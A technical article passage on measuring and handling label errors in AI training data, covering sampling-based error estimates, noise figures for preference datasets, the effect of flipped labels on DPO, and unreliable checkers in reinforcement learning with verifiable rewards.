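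The precision of the estimate depends on how many examples people read, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset once it is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many examples. With 30 errors in 500 examples, the estimate is still 6%, but the interval shrinks to between 4.1% and 8.5%.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends reading at least 500 examples, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, but few teams do. Only 18% of the surveyed papers with human annotation reported an error rate. The median rate was 6% and the median sample was 200, as in the example above, so a range of 3% to 10% for the true error rate is typical of the field.

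A larger sample can't make up for careless checking. The survey describes TACRED, a dataset that labels how two people, places or organizations mentioned in a sentence are related. Its makers inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later checked every example and found that 23.9% were wrong. Chance in choosing the sample can't explain such a large gap, though the survey presents it as a lesson about sample size. At the later team's rate, a random 300 examples would contain about 72 errors, and the makers found about 20. The makers were probably more lenient or understood the labels differently.

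Reviewers' mistakes can also make a dataset look worse than it is. If 3% of their settled answers are wrong, and those mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the dataset, an observed error rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of 3.2%. Rereading the 12 rejected labels takes little time and can catch correct labels that the reviewers rejected, but it won't reveal wrong labels that they confirmed.

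Someone who only has to accept or reject a dataset can often check fewer examples than someone estimating its error rate. Klie and colleagues borrow a method from factory inspection called acceptance sampling, which sets one error rate as good enough and a higher one as unacceptable. In its sequential form, reviewers check examples one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a dataset of labelled names in which 6.4% of sentences contain an error, with limits of 1% and 3%. The method needed about 92 sentences on average, whereas estimating the rate to within one percentage point took at least 803. The difference is smaller when the true rate lies between the two limits. For a dataset of film reviews with 2% errors, the version that needed the fewest examples used 462 on average, and the verdicts were inconclusive.

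### Rare faults and stratified samples

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but can miss a severe fault in a small part of the data. Suppose 600 of the 60,000 pairs passed through a faulty script that reversed half of them. The 300 reversed pairs make up 0.5% of the dataset, so a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, the reviewers will probably mistake it for an ordinary labeling error.

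A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the data into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number of examples from each. Useful groupings include the score itself, the source of the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the annotator. Here the reviewers might read 50 pairs from the faulty script's output and 150 from the rest:

| Stratum | Share of dataset | Pairs read | Wrong labels | Error rate |
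|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the faulty script | 1% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All other pairs | 99% | 150 | 3 | 2% |

The stratified sample makes the fault obvious, but the overall estimate has to weight each stratum by its share of the dataset: 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.5%. Dividing the 28 wrong labels by 200 would give 14%, which is too high because the sample deliberately overrepresents pairs from the faulty script.

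UltraFeedback's false 10s were a fault of this kind. A random sample of 200 responses would have contained one or two of them on average, with a 21% chance of containing none. Most of the 10s seem to have been false, so reviewing even 20 responses from each score value would very likely have exposed the problem.

Stratifying helps only if the strata are based on a feature that correlates with the fault and each stratum has enough examples. In the experiment with the two graduate students, exact agreement fell to 18% on responses by GPT-4o. But there were only 11 such responses, and the students agreed on two of them, so the 95% interval runs from 2% to 52%.

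Klie and colleagues point out that examples a program has flagged as suspicious give a biased estimate of the error rate, because the program selects examples that look wrong. Flagged examples therefore can't replace a random sample. For TACRED, a third team estimated an error rate of around 50% from a smaller, biased sample, before the full check found 23.9%.

### Published estimates for preference data

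Most published figures for preference data measure how often two sets of opinions agree. Only the last figure below measures errors, and it comes from text datasets in general.

| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two people voting on the same pair of MT-Bench answers | 37% differ with ties, 19% without | Disagreement |
| A reward model against people's labels in two datasets | 26.3% and 34.8% differ | Disagreement |
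| GPT-4 against students on 400 pairs | About 40% differ, or 31% against the students' majority | Disagreement |
| A reward model against UltraFeedback's labels | 22.9% differ | Disagreement |
| Reviewers checking labels in published text datasets | 6% wrong (median) | Error, as the reviewers saw it |

The often-cited claim that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are wrong comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They call these pairs "noisy", meaning that the label contradicts a ground truth such as experts' preferences. But they took the rates from other papers, which had mostly measured something else.

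Gao and colleagues take their rate for human labels, 19 to 37%, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and attribute the labels to crowd workers. The labels came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts. The 19 to 37% is how often these people disagreed with one another, and no ground truth was involved. The range reflects two ways of counting, with and without ties as a possible answer. Guessing would produce 33% agreement with ties and 50% without.

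The rates for reward models measure label errors even less directly. The 34.8% in the table is 100% minus the 65.2% agreement between Cui and colleagues' reward model and people's labels in WebGPT. The same subtraction for their model trained on overall scores would put WebGPT's noise at 38.0%, even though the labels were the same.

The claim has since spread. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts noise above 20% in many datasets and cites several of the same papers. It also argues that preference data typically have no true label, because annotators may legitimately differ. This makes it hard to say what the 20% figure measures.

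The usual evidence for UltraFeedback's scores comes from a test in which Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the rest came from three other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time and with their majority vote 68.6% of the time, while the students agreed with one another only 55 to 58% of the time. GPT-4 therefore matched a student about as well as another student did, which supports using GPT-4 in place of one student. But these agreement rates don't show how often GPT-4 or the students were right.

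Cui and colleagues came closer to measuring error on reasoning questions, where an answer can be objectively correct. They had another expert work out the right answers and counted how often one model beat the other. These counts closely matched the students' judgments, while GPT-4 had recorded fewer ties and more losses. So GPT-4 was probably wrong in at least some of the disagreements on those questions.

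The 22.9% comes from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, who compared UltraFeedback's labels with the scores of a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They used 8,000 pairs held out from training, so the sampling error is less than one percentage point. The figure is precise, but it doesn't reveal which side is wrong. If the reward model errs on a share a of the pairs, independently of the labels, then:

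label error rate = (0.229 − a) / (1 − 2a)

If the reward model were perfect, 22.9% of the labels would be wrong. If it erred on 10% of pairs, 16% of the labels would be wrong, and if it erred on 20%, 5% would be. When the label and the reward model are wrong in the same way, for instance because both favor a long but inaccurate answer, the pair counts as agreement. *When Data is the Algorithm* found similar disagreement, 20 to 30%, in four preference datasets including UltraFeedback, and suggests that some of the pairs contain nearly identical responses. A dataset of code pairs showed less disagreement, possibly because a syntax error or a missing feature is easier to spot.

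None of these comparisons establishes an error rate for UltraFeedback. A blind check of 500 of its pairs, with "no clear winner" as an option, would be more informative than all of them. Such checks are easier where answers are objectively right or wrong, and one found a 62% error rate in a sample of text-to-SQL problems.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Whether a dataset stores ratings or preferences affects which errors a check can find. HelpSteer2 allows a direct comparison because its annotators gave both. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators first rated each of two responses on five-point scales, including one for helpfulness. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

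The two formats mostly agree. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still preferred one of them overall in 45.5% of cases. A dataset that stored only the ratings would have lost those preferences, and a script that turned the ratings into pairs would have had to drop the ties or choose a winner arbitrarily.

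It is harder to say whether rankings or ratings are more reliable, because the usual statistics for the two aren't comparable. For example, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which also collected both, reports that people agreed on 62.7% of rankings and that their ratings differed by 1.08 points on average.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement on both preferences and helpfulness ratings with the same weighted version of kappa. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so "much better" against "much worse" counts far more than a one-step difference. For the raw preferences, weighted kappa was 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those votes were far apart, which raised it to 0.843. Removing the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The helpfulness ratings reached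 0.791 after similar processing.

Discarding the votes that disagree will raise agreement in any dataset, even one where people vote at random. The 0.489 is therefore better evidence of how consistently people judge these responses than the 0.878, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of good reliability. The cleaned pairs may well be better for training, since a model can learn little from a preference that averages zero. Comparing kappas across datasets requires checking whether each was calculated before or after such filtering.

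The preferences also lean slightly towards the response shown second, which won 41.6% of the time against 36.5% for the first. Annotators may favor whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The ratings lean the same way by about as much, so comparing the formats can't show which explanation is right, but showing the same pairs again in the opposite order would.

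Reward models learned about equally well from ratings and from preferences. Wang and colleagues trained models on each format and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0, and the best trained on preferences alone scored 92.7, which fell to 91.5 when training ignored the strength of the preferences. Training on the ratings first and then on the preferences gave 93.7, so each format seems to contain some information that the other lacks.

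## What random label flips do to preference training

The harm from a given error rate is easiest to work out when the errors are random flips. Every preference pair then has the same chance of having its chosen and rejected responses swapped, whatever the responses contain. This chance is the flip rate, e. Researchers can also create random flips on purpose by swapping a fixed share of the labels in an existing dataset, and then train a model on the result.

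### How flips shrink a learned preference

Suppose annotators who make no mistakes would prefer response A to response B with probability P. Once flips occur, the dataset can list A as chosen for two reasons. Either an annotator prefers A and the label survives, which has probability P(1 − e), or an annotator prefers B and the label flips, which has probability (1 − P)e. Together:

probability that the dataset lists A as chosen = e + (1 − 2e)P

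With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. Without flips, 90 of 100 labels would favor A. The flips turn 18 of those into votes for B and 2 of the other 10 into votes for A, leaving 74 for A.

Given enough data, a reward model or a DPO model learns 0.74 instead of 0.9, because nothing distinguishes a flipped vote from a real one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove this for DPO. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that the reward gap DPO learns is the logarithm of the odds in the flipped data. Here the gap falls from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The table gives the learned gap for three strengths of preference:

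| True probability that A wins | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

If people prefer response A to response B with probability P, where P is above one half, flipping each label at random with probability e multiplies the gap between P and one half by 1 − 2e. The gap stays positive as long as e is below one half, so the model still ranks A above B. When e is exactly one half, each label is equally likely to favor A or B, and when e is higher, the model learns the opposite of what people prefer.

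Random flips shrink the largest gaps the most. Without flips, the gap in the bottom row is about twice the one above it, but with 20% flips it is only 1.3 times as large. At that flip rate, no gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, even for a pair on which everyone agrees. A model trained on such data has trouble telling a slightly worse response from a terrible one.

With DPO, a smaller gap means the model's output changes less. If β is 0.5, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 81 compared with the starting model, while a gap of 1.05 multiplies it by only 8. In this idealized case, random flips work rather like stopping training early, because the model moves in the right direction but not as far.

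### How much more data flipped labels require

Few datasets have enough labels on any one pair for the flips to cancel out, so the model has to average over many similar pairs. With a flip rate of e, the margin by which A's votes outnumber B's shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, while the random variation in the votes stays about the same. Adding labels reduces that variation only by the square root of the increase, so making up for the flips takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

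With 20% of labels flipped, 60,000 pairs carry about as much information about which response is better as 21,600 correct pairs. With 30% flipped, the equivalent is about 9,600. The rule is most accurate when preferences are fairly even. When preferences are nearly unanimous, flips increase the number of labels needed by a larger multiple, but a few labels are still enough to show which response is preferred.

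Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) provide a check on this. They represented each pair by a list of numbers and the true preference by a direction, fitted a simple model to the labels, and measured the angle between the learned and true directions. If the rule is right, flips should multiply this angle by about 1/(1 − 2e), which averages 2.6 over flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The measured angle averaged 22 degrees with flips and 9 degrees with correct labels, or 2.6 times as large. Flips affected the strength of the learned preference more than its direction. At 40% flips, the total error was 87% of the size of the true preference, and shrinkage alone would produce an error of at least 80% of that size.

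Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive a similar requirement for fine-tuning a language model for a limited number of steps. They treat the model's internal representations of prompts as two clusters, one for each correct answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed then grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. With tight, widely separated clusters and plenty of data, errors on new pairs stay close to zero until the flip rate nears one half.

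They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets about a model's behavior, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. The first was about willingness to make "acausal trades", an idea from decision theory, and the second was about a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's representations of the two answers were more than three times as far apart in the first dataset, and its accuracy there held up to a higher flip rate. Across models, the distance was smallest for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model that was the least robust to flips on both datasets, and largest for an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was the most robust.

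One model can therefore tolerate more errors in the same dataset than another. But accuracy in these tests means ranking two given answers correctly, and random flips damage that part of a preference least.

### Why flipped pairs push hardest

DPO gives a pair more weight when the model's ranking conflicts with the label. Suppose a model has learned the correct gap of 2.20 and trains on the 100 labels from the example above. Each of the 74 labels that favor A has a weight of 0.1, for a total of 7.4. Each of the 26 that favor B has a weight of 0.9, for a total of 23.4. Because the labels favoring B have more total weight, the gap narrows until it reaches 1.05, where both totals are 19.2.

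Liang and colleagues warn that this weighting can amplify the effect of wrong labels. If the model treats all 100 pairs alike, the weighting only produces the shrinkage already described, but it causes further harm when the model can tell the pairs apart. Most pairs have a single label, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the gap widens in its favor, even if the label is wrong. A large model can fit the 74 labels and also memorize the 26 exceptions, and the flipped pairs contribute most strongly to this memorization because they have the largest weights. DPO also reuses the same pairs on every pass through the data, so each wrong label affects training repeatedly, whereas in RLVR the model writes new responses each time.

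Neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorize individual wrong labels later, which suggests that long training should be riskier than short training. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They flipped labels at random in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for one or two passes. Each model then answered 2,000 prompts, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 compared its answers with those of a model trained for two passes on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means that the two are equally good. They also measured how often each model ranked unflipped test pairs in agreement with their labels:

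| Flip rate | Win rate after one pass | Win rate after two passes | Accuracy after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 65.3% |

The second pass improved the win rate at every flip rate, so the benefit of the extra training outweighed any harm from memorization. It added 12 points with the original labels but only 8 with 30% of them flipped. Two passes could be too few to cause serious memorization, and the experiment didn't include a third.

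After two training passes, flipping 30% of the labels had lowered the win rate by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 1.4. As the shrinkage formula would suggest, the flips weakened the preference but kept the order of the responses. The model trained for two passes with 30% flips did slightly worse than the one trained for a single pass on the original labels. A loss from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) that corrects for a known flip rate recovered 5.5 points of the win rate at 30% flips but did not improve accuracy.

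A developer who tracks only accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore miss most of the damage. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found a related problem without flipping any labels. They trained models on UltraFeedback with several variants of DPO, and the model that ranked test pairs most accurately did not write the best responses. They conclude that ranking more weak preferences correctly, but fewer strong ones, can make the responses a model writes worse.

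### What the flip experiments found

The best-known result, reported by Gao and colleagues in 2024, is that ten percentage points more noise can cut the win rate by 30 points. Liang and colleagues repeat it, as do Xu, Ye and colleagues in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), but neither paper mentions that it applies only when the labels are already very bad. In the original experiments, the win rate fell by 20 to 30 points only when the noise rate was above 40%. Below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points.

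Gao and colleagues used T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels and later judged the results. The trained model's win rate against the model it started from was still above 50% with 45% of the labels wrong, and fell below 50% only when the labels were completely random.

The steep drop near one half makes sense, because going from 40% to 50% flips removes all the remaining signal. That drop has little bearing on a dataset with a 6% or 20% error rate. T5-Large is old and small by current standards, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the exact numbers.

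The table compares the experiments that trained with ordinary DPO:

| Experiment | Opponent in the comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, T5-Large, two tasks | Starting model | Under 10 points lost per 10 points of noise below 30%, then 20 to 30 lost above 40% |
| Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Model trained on original labels | 50.0, 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5% at 0, 10, 20 and 30% flips |
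| Xu and colleagues, Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | Starting model | 67.0, 60.1, 56.4, 64.7 and 64.4% at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% flips |
| Xu and colleagues, Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | Starting model | 87.0, 34.1, 30.0, 21.1 and 26.9% at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% flips |

The effect of flipping 10% of labels ranges from 4 points to 53, partly because the models are compared against different opponents. A model can beat its own starting model just by moving in the right direction, and random flips leave that direction mostly intact. When the opponent was trained on the original labels, any loss of strength lowers the result immediately.

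Against a third kind of opponent, a model trained on the same flipped data, more flips can raise the score. Cho and colleagues compared their noise-resistant method with ordinary DPO in this way. On Nectar-60k, another preference dataset, their method's average win rate rose from 50.0% with no added flips to 72.3% with 30%. This is probably because the flips harmed the DPO model more, not because they improved the other model.

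In another test, Cho and colleagues flipped 5, 10, 20 and 30% of the labels and compared the resulting models head-to-head with a DPO model trained on the original labels. The published results cover six methods designed to resist wrong labels, but not ordinary DPO trained on flipped labels. Even with these resistant methods, four of the six lost between 8 and 22.5 points as the flip rate rose from 5 to 30%. The other two changed by 5 points or less.

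Those figures come from Vicuna, a set of only 80 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of five or six points. Training adds more variation. Cho and colleagues trained ordinary DPO three times on the same unflipped data with different random seeds and compared the results with one of those models. The average Vicuna win rate was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so chance differences between training runs can be as large as the effect of 10% flips. Luo and colleagues provide the best current estimate for ordinary DPO, because they used 2,000 prompts and three training runs per flip rate, and their win rates varied by less than two points between runs. Their estimate covers only one small model and one dataset.

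The win rate also depends on the judge. In the T5 experiments, the judge's preferences defined the correct labels, so the win rate measured how well the model had learned those preferences. In the other experiments, the labels and the verdicts came from different models, so some of what the trained model learned may not have raised its win rate, even without flips.

The "0%" in these experiments means that researchers added no flips, but the original labels may still contain errors. If a dataset already has random errors at rate a and researchers flip a random share b of its labels, the fraction of the signal that survives is (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). If 10% of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% brings the total error rate to 34%, because some flips correct existing errors. UltraFeedback surely contains some wrong labels, so label errors had probably reduced the performance of the models in the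 table even at 0% added flips.

### When errors depend on the pair

Real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. The formula still works if each kind of pair has its own flip rate, but then each of those rates has to stay below one half, not just the average. Suppose annotators pick the wrong response in 60% of pairs with long responses, which make up a sixth of the dataset, and are always right otherwise. The overall error rate is only 10%, yet the model learns the wrong order for long responses, and more data of the same kind will reinforce the error.

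Xu and colleagues created errors of this sort. They built a small model that predicts an annotator's chance of making a mistake from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart their rewards are. They then flipped the pairs whose predicted probability reached 0.8, adjusting the model so that this flipped about the desired share of the dataset. Pairs with similar features therefore tended to flip together, so averaging over them can't cancel the errors.

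On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the pairs this way reduced DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, although its accuracy on test pairs fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%. The chosen and rejected responses in HH_Golden differ greatly in style and quality, so flipped pairs could teach the model to write distinctly worse responses, as well as weakening its preference for good ones. This explanation is plausible, but the 53-point fall differs so much from the other experiments' results that the experiment needs repeating, ideally with uniformly random flips for comparison. Xu and colleagues do not report how much win rates varied between training runs.

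Their UltraFeedback results are harder to interpret. The win rate fell at first and then rose by 8 points between 20% and 30% flips, while accuracy declined steadily. They adjusted the error model separately for each flip rate, so the kind of pair that flipped may have changed along with the number. For example, if flips at the higher rates happened to favor longer responses, the judge might have preferred the resulting model's answers. The model trained without flips also used the full dataset of 61,100 pairs, whereas the others used a filtered set of 42,400, so flips alone don't explain the first drop of 7 points. Two larger models, tested only at 20% and 40% flips, both got worse. Mistral-7B's win rate against its starting model was 45.8% at 20% flips and 35.4% at 40%, so at both rates DPO made it worse than it was without preference training.

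Luo and colleagues simulated random label flips and flips that were more common among pairs with a certain irrelevant feature. When that feature had a lopsided distribution, flips tied to it left the learned direction off by 34 degrees on average, compared with 22 degrees for random flips at the same rates. When the distribution was symmetrical, flips tied to the feature did no more harm than random ones, because their effects on the direction canceled out.

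Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold for unequal flip rates if the average rate is used. That seems safe only when the rates are unrelated to anything the model can detect in the responses.

### Errors on close pairs

Real errors are probably most common when the two responses are close in quality, as the disagreements between GPT-4 and people suggest. Errors that cluster on close pairs should do less harm than the same number of random flips. Suppose annotators toss a coin on the closest 40% of 60,000 pairs and are right about all the others. The error rate is 20%, but 36,000 pairs still have reliable labels, whereas flipping 20% of all labels at random leaves the equivalent of 21,600 correct pairs. The model would also have learned the least from the 24,000 pairs decided by coin toss.

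Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing random label flips with two kinds of noise that made errors more likely on close pairs. They did not find the expected difference, as all three did similar harm at equal noise rates. Their win rate, measured against the starting model, may have been too forgiving to show a difference at moderate noise rates. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with random flips and with errors that were more likely on close pairs, at matching noise rates, and report similar trends. But they measured only how often the model ranked given answers correctly, so it is still unclear whether errors on close pairs do less harm to what a model writes.

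The same experiments show how easily ordinary disagreement can be mistaken for error. To create one of the two kinds of noise on close pairs, Gao and colleagues drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, after dividing the reward gap by an adjustable number. Dividing by 1 leaves the formula unchanged, so the labels vary as the reward model would predict for ordinary annotators. Judging by the settings they list, about 21% of the labels for summaries and 29% of those for dialogue would then count as noise, because they differ from the reward model's ranking. A "noise rate" of 20 or 30% in a dataset like this might therefore include no mistakes.

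Errors on close pairs are also much harder to find. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for judging whether a single label was flipped, assuming that the true reward gap is known and that flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand. This rate is 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 40% for a gap of 0.41, compared with 50% for guessing. To identify every flip in a large dataset, all the gaps would have to be around the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 60,000 pairs that is 11, a preference so strong that only one annotator in 60,000 would disagree.

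Random flips in an experiment are as likely to fall on obvious pairs as on close ones, and flips on obvious pairs are easier to catch. A method that finds many artificial flips may therefore find far fewer of the mistakes that annotators make.

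## Wrong reference answers and unreliable checkers in reinforcement learning

A reward in RLVR can be wrong either because the reference answer in the dataset is wrong, like the 29 stored for the February question, or because the checker misjudges whether a response matches the reference answer, as when the checker rejected "twenty-eight".

Checker errors and wrong reference answers need different repairs. A checker tends to make the same mistake on many questions, so one change to its code can fix them all. A wrong reference answer affects a single question, so someone has to find and correct each one. A better checker won't help, because even a perfect one would reward only answers that match the wrong reference. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that checker errors are often fixable, while wrong answers in large datasets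 are a lasting problem.

A correct response can go unrewarded even when the stored answer is right and the checker compares correctly. This happens when a problem has two valid answers, the dataset stores only one, and the response gives the other.

### How J scales the learning signal

Two rates describe how well the rewards separate correct responses from incorrect ones. The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that earn the reward, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that earn it. J, also called Youden's index, is the difference:

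J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that tosses a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0. J is negative when incorrect responses earn the reward more often than correct ones.

GRPO compares each reward with the mean of its group. If the model answers a question correctly with probability s, the mean reward is the false-positive rate plus J × s, where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. On average, a correct response then scores J × (1 − s) above the mean, and an incorrect one scores J × s below it. With a perfect checker these distances are 1 − s and s, so checker errors multiply both by J. If the checker's verdicts flip at random with probability e, J is 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink a preference.

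GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors can change. The table gives the average advantages for a question that the model gets right half the time, in a large group:

| Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | J | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

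When the checker accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, the mean reward is 0.55. Correct responses average 0.80, which is 0.25 above the mean. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of about 0.50 gives +0.50. The model still learns to prefer correct responses, but the signal is half as strong.

When the checker accepts 50% of correct responses and 60% of incorrect ones, the mean reward is again 0.55. Correct responses now average 0.50, below the mean, so training makes them less likely.

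J can also be calculated for a single question. If the reference answer is wrong and the checker compares responses to it perfectly, correct responses never receive the reward. J is then zero if the model never gives that wrong answer, and negative if it sometimes does. A dataset with a high average J can therefore contain many questions with a negative J.

### How often checkers and reference answers are wrong

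Gupta and Joshi collected published error rates for many checkers. Three of them come with both rates, so J can be calculated:

| Checker | Correct responses rejected | Incorrect responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

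MATH-500 is a test of 500 competition problems. The 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM comes from artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a model's real mistakes.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers, and 35 to 58% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Small configuration choices can greatly change the acceptance rate. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The same audit found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, a false positive that an ordinary test could easily miss.

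Code checkers tend to accept wrong answers, because a wrong program can pass a short list of tests. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer list of tests rejected. But when someone inspected those programs, only about half were wrong, so the longer list had errors too. Tests written by a language model can also be too strict. In one set of repaired tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

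Error rates in reference answers vary just as widely. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming test, are wrong, compared with 62% of the text-to-SQL examples that Zhu and Kang checked.

A checker's error rates can also vary widely between questions, which a single J does not show. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that judged answers without seeing a reference. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, and it accepted more wrong answers when a stronger model had written them.

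### Training with a known J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested whether J predicts what training does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the results of the unit tests at random. The starting model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. After two passes through the data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

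| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The last row uses the same acceptance rates as the negative example above. Each update was only slightly biased towards incorrect programs, but over 1,410 steps the bias removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the problems.

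Rad and colleagues also derive an equation for how fast a model stops giving incorrect responses. The speed is proportional to J, so they expect training with a J of 0.5 to take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. Given unlimited training, any positive J should lead to the same final accuracy. The experiment supports the prediction about direction but can't confirm the one about final accuracy, because training ended while the runs with errors were still behind.

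The equation also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, no matter how long training continues.

### Evidence that RLVR tolerates errors

The best-known evidence that models can improve despite wrong rewards comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on reference answers that were supposed to be all wrong. Its MATH-500 score rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct answers. Even rewards assigned at random raised the score by 21.4 points.

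In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards instead of replacing reference answers. For a random 40% of questions, they rewarded every incorrect response and none of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. When they flipped rewards for 50% of questions, which makes J zero, training collapsed.

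Flipping 40% of the rewards leaves a J of 0.2, so we would expect some learning, but this doesn't explain why performance fell so little. Lv and colleagues suggest that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of the answer. The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model began to reason for so long that it ran out of space for an answer.

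This result also weakens the evidence that training tolerates wrong rewards. If rewards that ignore the answer can take a model from 5% to 70%, most of the improvement didn't depend on which answers were right. Part of it probably came from learning to put the answer where the checker looks for it. Wrong rewards could have reduced only the last few points of improvement, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 of those points.

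Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied programming, where running tests gives nearly error-free scores to compare against. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems and rewarded each program for the share of three tests it passed. They reversed every test result for a random share of groups. They selected these groups anew on each pass, so a problem scored wrongly on one pass could be scored correctly on the next.

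Without flips, the model's score late in training averaged 0.890 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average stayed within one percentage point of that at flip rates up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. The true losses could be larger, because there were only 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20% flips, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model also kept receiving a correct penalty for responses without a code block, which would have taught it something even if every test result had been random.

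### Wrong answers that were right

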